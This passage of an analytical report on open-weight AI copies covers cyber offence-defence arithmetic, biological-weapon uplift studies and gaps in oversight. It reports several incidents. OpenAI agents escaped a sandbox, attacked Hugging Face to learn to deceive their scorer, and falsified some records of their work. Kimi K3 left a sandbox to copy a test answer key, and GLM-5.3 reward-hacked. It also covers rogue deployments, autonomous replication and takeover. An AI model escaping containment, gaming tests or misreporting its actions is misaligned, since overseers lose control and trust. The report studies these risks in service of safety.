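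A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has $n$ flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability $p$. If every machine receives every fix before an attack, attackers can use only the flaws they find and defenders miss. On average there are $np(1-p)$ of these. As $p$ increases, this number rises until each side finds half the flaws, then falls toward zero as defenders come to find nearly everything attackers do.

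Now suppose a given machine lacks any particular fix with probability $u$, and attackers can learn of every fixed flaw by studying the patch. The average number of flaws they can use against that machine becomes

$$A = n\big[p(1-p) + pu\big]$$

The added term, $pu$, represents flaws that defenders have found and fixed but that remain on this machine. For a program with ten flaws, the results are as follows.

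| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Usable flaws if every machine has every fix | Usable flaws if each fix is missing from one machine in five |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 0.1 | 2.1 |

Better models eventually leave attackers almost no usable flaws if updating is perfect. But when fixes are missing, attackers keep about two however good the models become, and at that point only delivering fixes faster would help.

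Giving defenders a stronger model than attackers have removes only part of the danger. If defenders find 90% of flaws and attackers find 50%, the number of flaws known only to attackers falls from 0.9 to 0.5. But the number of usable flaws from missing fixes stays at 1.8, because attackers learn about those flaws from the defenders' patches.

In practice, two people running the same model will tend to find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. Programmers also keep adding new flaws. Dontje and Younan expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has checked the backlog of old code and developers use it to check new code before release. They compare this pattern with format string flaws, a type of bug researchers identified in 2000. Discoveries of those flaws peaked in 2005 and then declined.

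Garfinkel and Dafoe's result also assumes that defenders invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that an attacker who invests something will gain on a defender who invests nothing. Many small organisations invest almost nothing in defence, so the balance could get worse for them even as it improves for browsers.

The same pattern need not hold outside software. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the balance between attack and defence varies widely between technologies, with missiles probably favouring the attacker. They add that this balance matters most when a field nears a performance ceiling. At that point, a leading laboratory can no longer protect people by having a better model, because the copies are about as good.

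*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that pushing the balance towards defence is probably more useful than asking which side it favours. That is sensible advice for a government deciding where to spend money, but a developer about to publish a model's weights still has to estimate which side will gain more, because it can't take the weights back.

### Evidence that would decide the argument

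Records of harm, such as financial losses, interrupted hospital services and failures of power or water systems, would do more to settle the disagreement than further counts of published flaws, which both sides expect to rise. If Lambert is right, these harms should keep rising as before, but faster. A step change would break from that trend, with kinds of damage or numbers of victims that were previously rare.

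To separate the effect of open weights from that of AI in general, researchers could measure how long attackers take to exploit each vulnerability after its fix is published. If that time drops after the open-weight model GLM-5.3 is released in August and again after Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, but not after similar closed models are released, open weights are a likely cause. Several developers release models every month, so the dates alone will be ambiguous. Police could get better evidence by checking which models criminals were running on seized servers.

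Comparing which organisations suffer break-ins could help settle the dispute between Delangue and Papadatos. If Papadatos is right, the additional attacks will mostly hit organisations that take months to install fixes. If Delangue is right, organisations that use open models for defence will suffer fewer break-ins than similar ones that don't. Organisations that adopt new security tools early are usually better run anyway, so a fair comparison would have to match them with non-adopters that have similar staff, budgets and past records.

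Researchers could also repeat the browser experiment now, using Kimi K3.1 Pro on Chrome and GLM-5.3 on Firefox, where Mozilla has since removed the second flaw it relied on. If both attempts failed at the same cost, that would suggest well-funded defenders can stay ahead of models anyone can download. If Kimi broke into Chrome within days of a published fix, weekly updates would no longer be enough for either browser.

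## How would wide access change the risk of biological weapons?

A biological attack could be more dangerous than hacking because a contagious disease spreads by itself and nobody can recall it. Software companies can often publish a fix within days of learning of an attack, but a new vaccine takes months or years to develop, test and manufacture, and health workers then have to reach people one at a time. In a hypothetical outbreak where each infected person infects two others after five days, one case would lead to about 1,000 new cases on day 50 and about a million on day 100.

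But biology is also harder for the attacker. An AI agent can attack a computer network many times and see at once whether it got in, whereas a failed biology experiment can waste weeks. A person working in secret may never find out what went wrong.

### Where a model could help

Someone who wants to cause mass harm with a biological weapon has to plan the work, obtain materials and equipment, succeed in the laboratory and then release the weapon. Failure at any stage usually ends the attempt.

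A model can help most with planning. It can explain research papers to a beginner, compare methods and point out mistakes. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can also begin to operate specialist biology software, which could help people who lack the training to use it. But a model can't supply materials or equipment, and a person still has to do the laboratory work, though the model can suggest why something failed. Release is also physical work, and a plan that looks sound may fail in practice.

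Much of the disagreement is about tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years.

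Jia and her co-authors, who work for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue that the simplest route to harm requires only the basic skills. If they are right, inexperience would delay an attacker by weeks or months rather than years. Outsiders can't easily check their claim, because publishing the supporting details would be dangerous.

### What open-weight models know

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own Beam, with human experts on four written biology tests.

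| Test | Expert reference score | Beam | Best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 61% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the Human Pathogen test, and the weakest scored 48.3%. On three of the tests, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement in a list and no incorrect ones. A model that judged each of six statements correctly 90% of the time would get about 53% of such questions right, so scores on these tests understate how accurately a model judges individual statements.

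Closed models reached expert level earlier. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Researchers did not know whether a beginner could use such knowledge, so they began running trials with people.

### Do models help beginners?

Models help beginners a good deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave hard biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. People were 4.16 times as accurate with access to leading models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). With the models, they also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly nine in ten reported little difficulty getting sensitive information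 despite the models' safeguards.

A critical commentary, *Novice Uplift?*, puts participants' accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so most answers were still wrong. Only ten participants worked on the written and multiple-choice tests, which makes the comparison with experts less certain. But models working alone often did better than the people using them, so a more skilful user could probably have got more help.

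*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, which found much less benefit. The trial randomly assigned 77 beginners to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the usual safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%).

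The models may still have helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

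The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They provided the laboratory and materials, so the trial did not measure how hard those are to get.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had given a lot of bad advice. Many readers had taken the result as evidence that beginners lack practical skill. One task began with choices participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve people then succeeded in the laboratory, so the success rate for the practical part may have been 41% (12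 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

The 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers, in which case 41% would be too high for beginners in general. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. A repeat of the trial might therefore show a larger benefit.

AISI reported that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory plan for recreating a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also reports that in its internal studies, beginners have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks.

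These results fit the conclusion of the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. But the laboratory trial tested only beginners, so it can't show how much models help trained biologists. Trained biologists are better at spotting a model's mistakes and already have the practical skills, so models might increase their ability to do harm sooner than they would for beginners.

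### How developers judge the risk

Before releasing Beam, Reflection AI ran its own trial with 20 people who had no science education. Each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, using either Beam or the open-weight model Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. Experts designed the scoring. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of the Kimi group's combined total.

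Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives beginners material help. The trial can't establish this because it had no group working without AI. It was also very small. If one of ten users does well, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The risk depends on rare successes, so the person who scored 56 matters more than the median score of zero. However, a plan that scores well might still fail in practice.

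The company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that Beam adds no material risk compared with similar open-weight models. In *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta similarly considered the release of one of its models unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe because the model scored no higher than comparable open models.

Either company may be right about its own model. But both assessed only the risk their models added beyond that of existing models, so a model as dangerous as the existing ones could still get a reassuring rating.

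### Why scarce chips offer little protection

A person asking for advice uses very little computing power. The heaviest AI user in the trial by Hong and colleagues used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. At the price AISI used for GLM-5.2, $46 per 100 million tokens, those tokens would cost about 64 cents. The 10,000 agents in the earlier example would use more than 600,000 times as many tokens in 88 hours.

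Running a model privately costs more, but not prohibitively so. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier, renting 20 chips to run Kimi K3 for all 156 hours of the trial's sessions would cost about $9,400. A smaller model would need fewer chips.

Limited access to chips would hardly slow one person asking questions about biology. Computing power would matter more if a model had to do original research, for example by testing many designs in simulation. Even then, extra copies of the model couldn't do the laboratory work for the person using them.

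### Was knowledge ever the obstacle?

Sceptics doubt that better advice would lead to many more attacks, because few people want to kill large numbers of strangers with a disease. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Hardly any biology graduates have attempted an attack, which suggests that fewer people have the intent to attack than the knowledge.

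Much of the relevant science was also public before chatbots existed. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory and treats skill rather than knowledge as the main barrier in many cases. The low completion rates in Hong and colleagues' trial support this view.

People who take the risk more seriously reply that few people have both the intent and the expertise. Becoming a biologist takes years, mostly among colleagues who might notice alarming behaviour. A model could privately provide some of that expertise to a person who already has the intent. It wouldn't have to help most beginners, because one successful person or small group would be enough for an attack.

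Both sides can cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. In the early 1990s it had money, scientifically trained members and a clear wish to kill on a large scale, yet its biological attacks failed, which supports the sceptics. But the cult failed partly because its members misunderstood the material they were working with, and a capable adviser might have corrected them.

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that raised concerns about biological weapons (recounted in Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). The cases don't prove that anybody was building a weapon, since legitimate research can look similar. Anthropic could find and block the conversations only because it hosts Claude.

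### How a small change could matter

A simple calculation shows why people who agree that success is unlikely can still disagree about the danger. The expected number of successful attacks per year is

$$E = A \times p_{\text{plan}} \times p_{\text{materials}} \times p_{\text{lab}} \times p_{\text{release}}$$

where $A$ is the number of serious attempts per year and each $p$ is the chance of getting through a stage after passing the earlier ones. All the numbers below are invented. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, and the chances of success are 10% for planning, 20% for materials, 5% for laboratory work and 20% for release. Models then improve some of these numbers.

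| Invented case | Attempts per year | Planning | Laboratory work | Expected successes per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 20 | 10% | 5% | 0.004 | 250 years |
| Better planning | 20 | 40% | 5% | 0.016 | 63 years |
| Better planning and laboratory help | 20 | 40% | 7% | 0.022 | 45 years |
| The same help, with twice as many attempts | 40 | 40% | 7% | 0.045 | 22 years |

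Even in the last case, the chance of a successful attack in any one year is below 5%. But if the average successful attack killed a million people, expected deaths would rise from 4,000 a year to about 45,000. A small increase in the number of capable attackers can therefore matter a lot if the worst attacks could kill very many people.

The numbers in the table are open to dispute even if the formula is right. If the chance of success in the laboratory started at 0.01% instead of 5%, the average wait in the last case would be about 11,000 years. The table also assumes that people who need a model to plan would do as well in the laboratory as people who can plan alone. Those who need a model would probably do worse, so better planning would raise the risk by less than the table shows.

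In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people or causes $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% after respondents learned the results of Hong and colleagues' trial.

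The respondents also considered a future trial in which 25% of beginners with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7% for that scenario. The increase was much less than fivefold, perhaps because many possible outbreaks would involve accidents or people who already have the skills.

The respondents expected about 7% of the AI group to finish if the trial were repeated with 2026 models. They had predicted 27% for the original trial, where the actual figure was 5.2%, so they may now be overcorrecting. The newer models also give better advice, which is a reason to think 7% is too low.

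## What happens to safety oversight when nobody controls the copies?

Most AI oversight works through the developer. Governments and outside testers can examine a model, but they rely on the developer to delay its release, watch how people use it, report accidents and switch it off. Nobody can do these things for an ungoverned copy.

| Tool | What the developer of a closed model does | What happens with an ungoverned copy |
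|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Fixes or holds back a model that does badly | The tests don't cover later changes to the model |
| Safety framework | Adds safeguards when the model reaches a danger threshold | The person running the copy has made no such commitment |
| Monitoring | Searches logs for misuse and blocks accounts | Only the person running the copy can see what it does |
| Incident reports | Explains what went wrong and which model was involved | Outsiders may never learn which model was involved |
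| Withdrawal | Stops serving the model | Existing copies keep working |

### Tools that need a developer

Testing before release protects people only if the developer can still act on the result. Moonshot, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, British and American government testers examined the model's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The result was reassuring, but if it had been worrying, they would have had at most eleven days to persuade Moonshot to change its plans. The American government now reviews frontier models as part of their release, but by mid-August it had not decided what to do about open ones, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

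A safety framework is a developer's written policy on what it will do if a model becomes dangerous. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone (safe to release), a yellow zone (tolerable with extra safeguards) and a red zone (too dangerous to release). For a closed model in the yellow zone, the extra safeguards are mostly identity checks on customers, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and supervision of where customers use it. All of these stop working once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced team could make it do after modifying it, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

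Incident reporting depends on somebody who knows what happened and is willing to disclose it. When Hugging Face disclosed its break-in on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI came forward five days later, according to *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026), though the law may not have required it to. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) explains that California and New York require large AI companies to disclose only incidents that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the attack either, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If somebody had launched the same attack from a private copy, Hugging Face might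 still not know which model was responsible.

### What people can still do about copies

Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. A bad result can't change the model, but companies can use it to decide against installing the model, and defenders can use it to learn what to prepare for. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, and that tampering with it, as an attacker would, gives a better idea of the worst case. But no institute could do this for every altered version that people upload, and models increasingly behave differently when they detect a test.

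Hosting sites and cloud companies are in a better position to act because they can still identify their customers. Tse and colleagues consider identity checks and usage monitoring by these companies the main tools that remain. These tools should work best for the largest models. Kimi K3 needs about 20 high-end chips, which most people would have to rent, whereas people can run a smaller model on a home computer without a cloud company knowing. Hosting sites also have trouble enforcing conditions of use, because people who alter a model and upload the result often leave the conditions out.

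Under the code of practice for the EU's AI Act, a company that significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk becomes its legal "provider" and takes on the duties of one. Regulators can enforce this against an identifiable business, but not against an anonymous uploader. Researchers are developing ways to trace an altered model back to its original, which could help investigators, though a determined person can defeat these methods.

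Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, remains unsettled. Tse and colleagues treat responsibility as an open question when somebody modifies an open-weight model to do harm. The person who modified it is the obvious one to hold responsible, but someone with $100,000 can't pay for $1 billion of damage, even if the police find them. The original developer might be able to pay, but it had no control over the copy.

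Making developers liable for modifications they could have foreseen would encourage them to be careful before release, when they still have control. It might also shift publishing to developers in countries whose courts won't enforce such claims.

### Will the danger appear first inside the leading laboratories?

In early 2025, soon after DeepSeek published R1, some people in AI safety argued that nobody had a plan for loss of control in open-weight models. Research on AI control develops ways to use a model safely even if it might act against its operator, such as having a second model check its work. These methods help only if the operator wants them, and some operators won't. In April 2023, for example, an anonymous developer gave an early AI agent named ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, though it did no serious damage.

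The common reply was that the danger would appear first at the leading laboratories, because they have the most capable models. The world would then have a warning and time to respond before open-weight models caught up.

This assumes that a laboratory would tell people about the danger. In 2025 even Anthropic, whose disclosure policy was perhaps the strongest, committed to publishing safety test summaries only for models it had deployed. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that incidents related to the Hugging Face attack had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

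People would also have to agree on what counts as a warning. Researchers have no accepted standard for when a model's behaviour is a serious sign of lost control, so a company can treat each case as a bug to fix. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI control, doubted in 2024 that a developer would stop using a model even after catching it trying to escape.

Even a clear warning might come too late for lawmakers. Copies now lag frontier models by only a few months, whereas the EU's AI Act was proposed in April 2021 and came into force in August 2024. Emergency orders are quicker, but they work only if there is a company to obey them. A single developer that kept publishing would also undo the restraint of all the others.

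Shlegeris replied differently to the 2025 argument. He argued that the world is better off if some developers, preferably the more powerful ones, keep their models under control, even if others run dangerous models without safeguards. The controlled models could help defend against attacks from the uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources and in research.

This is a good reason to keep working on AI control even though some people will ignore it. The argument is more convincing for hacking than for biology, where defence is much slower. It also depends on the leading developers controlling their own models.

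### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, it had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran them as agents inside a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet.

Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, describes 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate but that found a way to communicate and escaped together. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Constantin reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud systems.

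According to early accounts, the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, found that they already had a general way to get the answers. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn how to deceive the automatic scorer, which they expected to check how they had got their answers. The agents were cheating on a test, and Cotra's account gives no sign that they were trying to survive or gain power for its own sake.

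The investigation still found behaviour that worried Cotra. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, and about 7% of transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records were small and fairly obvious, but Cotra couldn't rule out better-hidden ones.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. Constantin reports that an internal team noticed models reaching the internet in late May, and that a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June. Staff decided the test didn't need to stop. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also describes several missed signs. Shlegeris's doubt about how developers would react to an escape looks justified, at least in this case.

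The incident gives some support to the view that the danger will appear first in leading laboratories, because it did appear first in one, and the public heard about it. But OpenAI set the terms on which outsiders learned the details. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, had six days on OpenAI's premises, and the company could redact their report. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

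OpenAI says the system-level guardrails in its ordinary products would have recognised the agents' attack as unsafe. Somebody running an open-weight model privately may have no such guardrails. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Anyone who trains a downloaded model further could make the same mistake, probably with fewer people watching for it.

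Cotra expects that within about six months, agents will be capable of setting up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running secretly inside an AI company. Cotra thinks this could eventually lead to a takeover, as the company hands more of its work to systems the agents have compromised. This is a personal forecast, and a takeover would also require several later failures. It applies to the leading companies, where agents would have the most computing power to seize, while a runaway copy at a small firm would start with far less.

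### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

In August the security company Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3 had left a sandbox made by AISI. According to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), the model went online, copied the test's answer key from GitHub and read the solution, but did not attack anyone.

In The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026), Yaron Singer, the head of Frontier Security, blamed the model's lack of guardrails. Ticong's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (2026) reports a dispute about whether the sandbox was set up properly. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, attributes the escape to a configuration flaw.

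If the sandbox had a gap, the case is weak evidence of whether K3 could break out of a secure one. It does show that the model would use a forbidden shortcut when it found one, and that professional AI testers can leave such a gap. An ordinary company running K3 is likely to be less careful. OpenAI could change its own test systems after July, but everyone who runs K3 has to secure their own.

*Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another kind of disobedience, found by the security company Irregular. Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output code it remembered from training, but the model repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular interprets this as reward hacking, which means earning a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

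This is weaker evidence about loss of control than the OpenAI case. The model didn't leave its environment or resist anyone, and it may have been bad at keeping remembered code out of its answers. But it also refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once. A model that can carry out a multi-step attack and doesn't reliably follow limits could do damage that its operator never asked for.

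None of these cases shows that publishing weights makes a model more likely to disobey, and the worst involved a closed model at a leading company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that laboratories can no longer guarantee their agents will stay inside test environments. Open weights mainly make the problem harder to correct.

### Could a copy keep itself running?

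Loss of control would be much harder to reverse if a model could keep itself running without human help, an ability researchers call autonomous replication. To do this, it would have to obtain money or computing power, install itself on new machines, repair faults and restart elsewhere when somebody shut it down.

Open weights remove one obstacle to a model copying itself, because it doesn't first have to steal its weights from its developer, as a closed model would. An agent running on Kimi K3 could download the model's weights like anybody else. They total 2.8 terabytes, which would take a little over six hours to download at one gigabit per second.

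Paying for chips is harder. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier, keeping Kimi K3 running would cost $1,440 a day, or about $526,000 a year. A smaller model on a single $3-an-hour chip would cost about $26,000 a year but would be less able to earn the money.

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) separately tested the abilities a model would need to replicate on its own, using 20 families of tasks. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in nine when given the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and copy weights out of systems with simple protections, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. AISI concluded that they didn't yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. Models have improved a great deal since, so those scores are weak evidence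 of what today's models could do.

Two cases from 2026 provide evidence on parts of the problem. GLM-5.3 coordinated work across several machines in Irregular's simulated networks and repaired its own scripts. According to Booth, the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept their coordinating software running over a weekend by moving it between online services. But those agents depended on a model that OpenAI was running and could stop. Neither case involved a model that paid its own operating costs.

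A person could also supply what the model lacks by opening an account, passing the identity checks and paying the first bills. Someone may therefore set up the first self-sustaining system deliberately.

Whether such copies spread would depend on how fast they multiply and how fast people shut them down. Suppose the number of copies $N$ grows by a fraction $g$ each month, and hosts and police then remove a fraction $s$:

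$$N_{t+1} = N_t\,(1+g)(1-s)$$

If the copies earn enough to grow by 20% a month and people remove 10% of them each month, the total rises by 8% a month and doubles in nine months. If people remove 20%, it falls by 4% a month. The break-even removal rate is $g/(1+g)$, where $g$ is the monthly growth rate, or about 17% here. These rates are invented, but in general defenders can make the total shrink without finding every copy. A more capable model would presumably grow faster and be harder to find, and copies on private or stolen machines wouldn't appear in any cloud company's records.

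### Do copies make leading developers less willing to slow down?

A developer that delays a model to make it safer gives up some of its lead. How much it loses depends on how others catch up.

Suppose a new capability earns its developer an extra $100 million a month until an open-weight model matches it, normally five months after release, and the developer is considering two more months of safety testing. If followers can copy the capability only by distilling the released model, the testing delays them too, and the developer still earns $500 million, but two months later. If followers would reach the capability on a fixed date through their own research, the delay shortens the developer's lead to three months and cuts its extra earnings to $300 million. Distillation seems to explain part of the catch-up but not all of it, so the developer would probably lose some, but not all, of that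 $200 million difference.

Measures against distillation could make it easier for developers to be cautious, but they could also encourage developers to keep their best models internal for longer, so fewer people would be able to notice problems. The model most responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal.

Waiting a few months can help, at least for hacking, although a developer may also think it achieves nothing if an open-weight model will have the same ability by then. Project Glasswing used a delay of that length to let defenders fix flaws before GLM-5.3 appeared, though a delay is less useful when nobody uses the time.

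Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive checks for an open-weight release that exceeds the closed frontier, and lighter ones for a release well below it. Because this standard of comparison changes as models spread, a model that would have needed intensive checks this year may need only light ones next year. Tse and colleagues therefore also ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

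Shlegeris's argument can also count against slowing down. If the world needs the strongest models to be under control, a careful developer has a reason to stay ahead of careless ones. But a developer that rushes has less time to learn to control its models, and after July 2026 it is hard to assume that the leading companies have already learned this. The argument therefore favours speed only if careful developers can stay ahead and still control their models.

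### What open weights give safety researchers

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR responded to the Hugging Face attack by listing what outsiders would need to investigate such incidents properly. Open weights would meet only some of those needs.

| What investigators need | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
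| To run the model and reproduce the behaviour | The developer must agree | Anyone with enough chips can do it |
| Complete transcripts | The developer has them | Whoever ran the copy has them, if they kept any |
| Interviews with staff | The developer must agree | The developer must agree, and the copy's operator may be unknown |
| A search of the training data | The developer must agree | Usually the same, because few developers publish the data |

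Being able to run the model is still valuable. Outside researchers could repeat the Kimi K3 test in a properly closed sandbox and see whether the model still looked for a way out, which would help settle the dispute. They couldn't do that with OpenAI's internal model without the company's permission. Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, researchers can also repeat an experiment on the same version years later.

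Poorly funded research groups benefit most from the copies, since they can study a capable model without paying to train one. A model several months old is good enough for many experiments. But researchers studying how the most capable models deceive or cooperate need access to those models, because results from weaker ones may not carry over.

Tse and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers and auditors access to the weights without publishing them, which would preserve many of the benefits of publishing them. But the developer would then choose who gets access, and could refuse the researchers most likely to find fault.

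## What would the world look like if the copied systems were superintelligent?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so any account of a world full of copied ones depends on its assumptions. The first is that somebody could copy a superintelligence at all, which is less certain than the copying of 2026 suggests.

### Could anyone distil a superintelligence?

A superintelligence would be valuable mainly because it could solve problems that people can't. Its solutions would often be short even when finding them took a long search. A student model trained on a thousand of its new proofs would learn those proofs and some of their techniques, but perhaps not how to choose a technique for the next problem. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues found a similar but simpler problem when small models trained on ChatGPT's outputs picked up its confident style but not its accuracy.

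Small flaws in a copy also add up over long tasks. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A teacher that gets 99.99% of steps right finishes 90% of such tasks, while a student that gets 99.9% right finishes 37%. At 10,000 steps, the teacher still succeeds 37% of the time and the student almost never does. A short test would hardly distinguish the two. Real agents repair many of their mistakes, so the gap would be smaller, but still widest on the longest and hardest work.

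A copier can improve the student model beyond what the copied text teaches it by training it further with reinforcement learning. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as with a proof or a program, and badly where checking takes months or requires judgement, as with a medical treatment or a negotiating strategy. So a copy would probably catch up first in mathematics and programming.

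The copier could also ask the teacher how to build a better model. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that a single breakthrough in cheaper training could undo a policy of keeping AI in a few hands. A superintelligence would be an unusually good source of such breakthroughs. Its developer would presumably block direct requests, but would struggle to distinguish a copier's question about faster matrix arithmetic from anyone else's.

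A medium-sized company could afford to run a superintelligence with ten times as many parameters as Kimi K3, though most individuals could not. It would need about 200 high-end chips, which would cost $600 an hour at the rental price assumed earlier. A student model small enough for a home computer would probably lose some of the teacher's broad abilities.

The teacher or its developer might also resist copying. A superintelligent monitor could link thousands of accounts that human analysts would treat as unrelated, and give those accounts answers that are correct but useless for training. The developer could sell only finished results, such as a drug design, instead of conversations, leaving no reasoning to imitate. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, describes fast16, sabotage software that quietly spoiled certain kinds of scientific work. Clark suggests that a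 superintelligence might use similar methods to stop rivals from being created.

A teacher model with aims of its own might prefer to spread. AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, warns that a capable enough system could send its own weights to the outside world. Nobody can say in advance whether a superintelligence would resist being copied or assist it.

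Distillation alone would probably produce a system weaker than its teacher. The copy might still far exceed people in fields where answers are easy to check, including some dangerous ones. Others could also get the full ability without distillation, through theft, publication or independent rediscovery. The scenarios below assume copies arrive by one of these routes.

### Four variables

The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* builds five scenarios by varying how fast AI improves and whether one actor or many develop it. Once copies are circulating, the developer no longer decides who has the system, and four other variables matter more: the lag, who has inference compute, the offence–defence balance, and whether copies do what their holders want.

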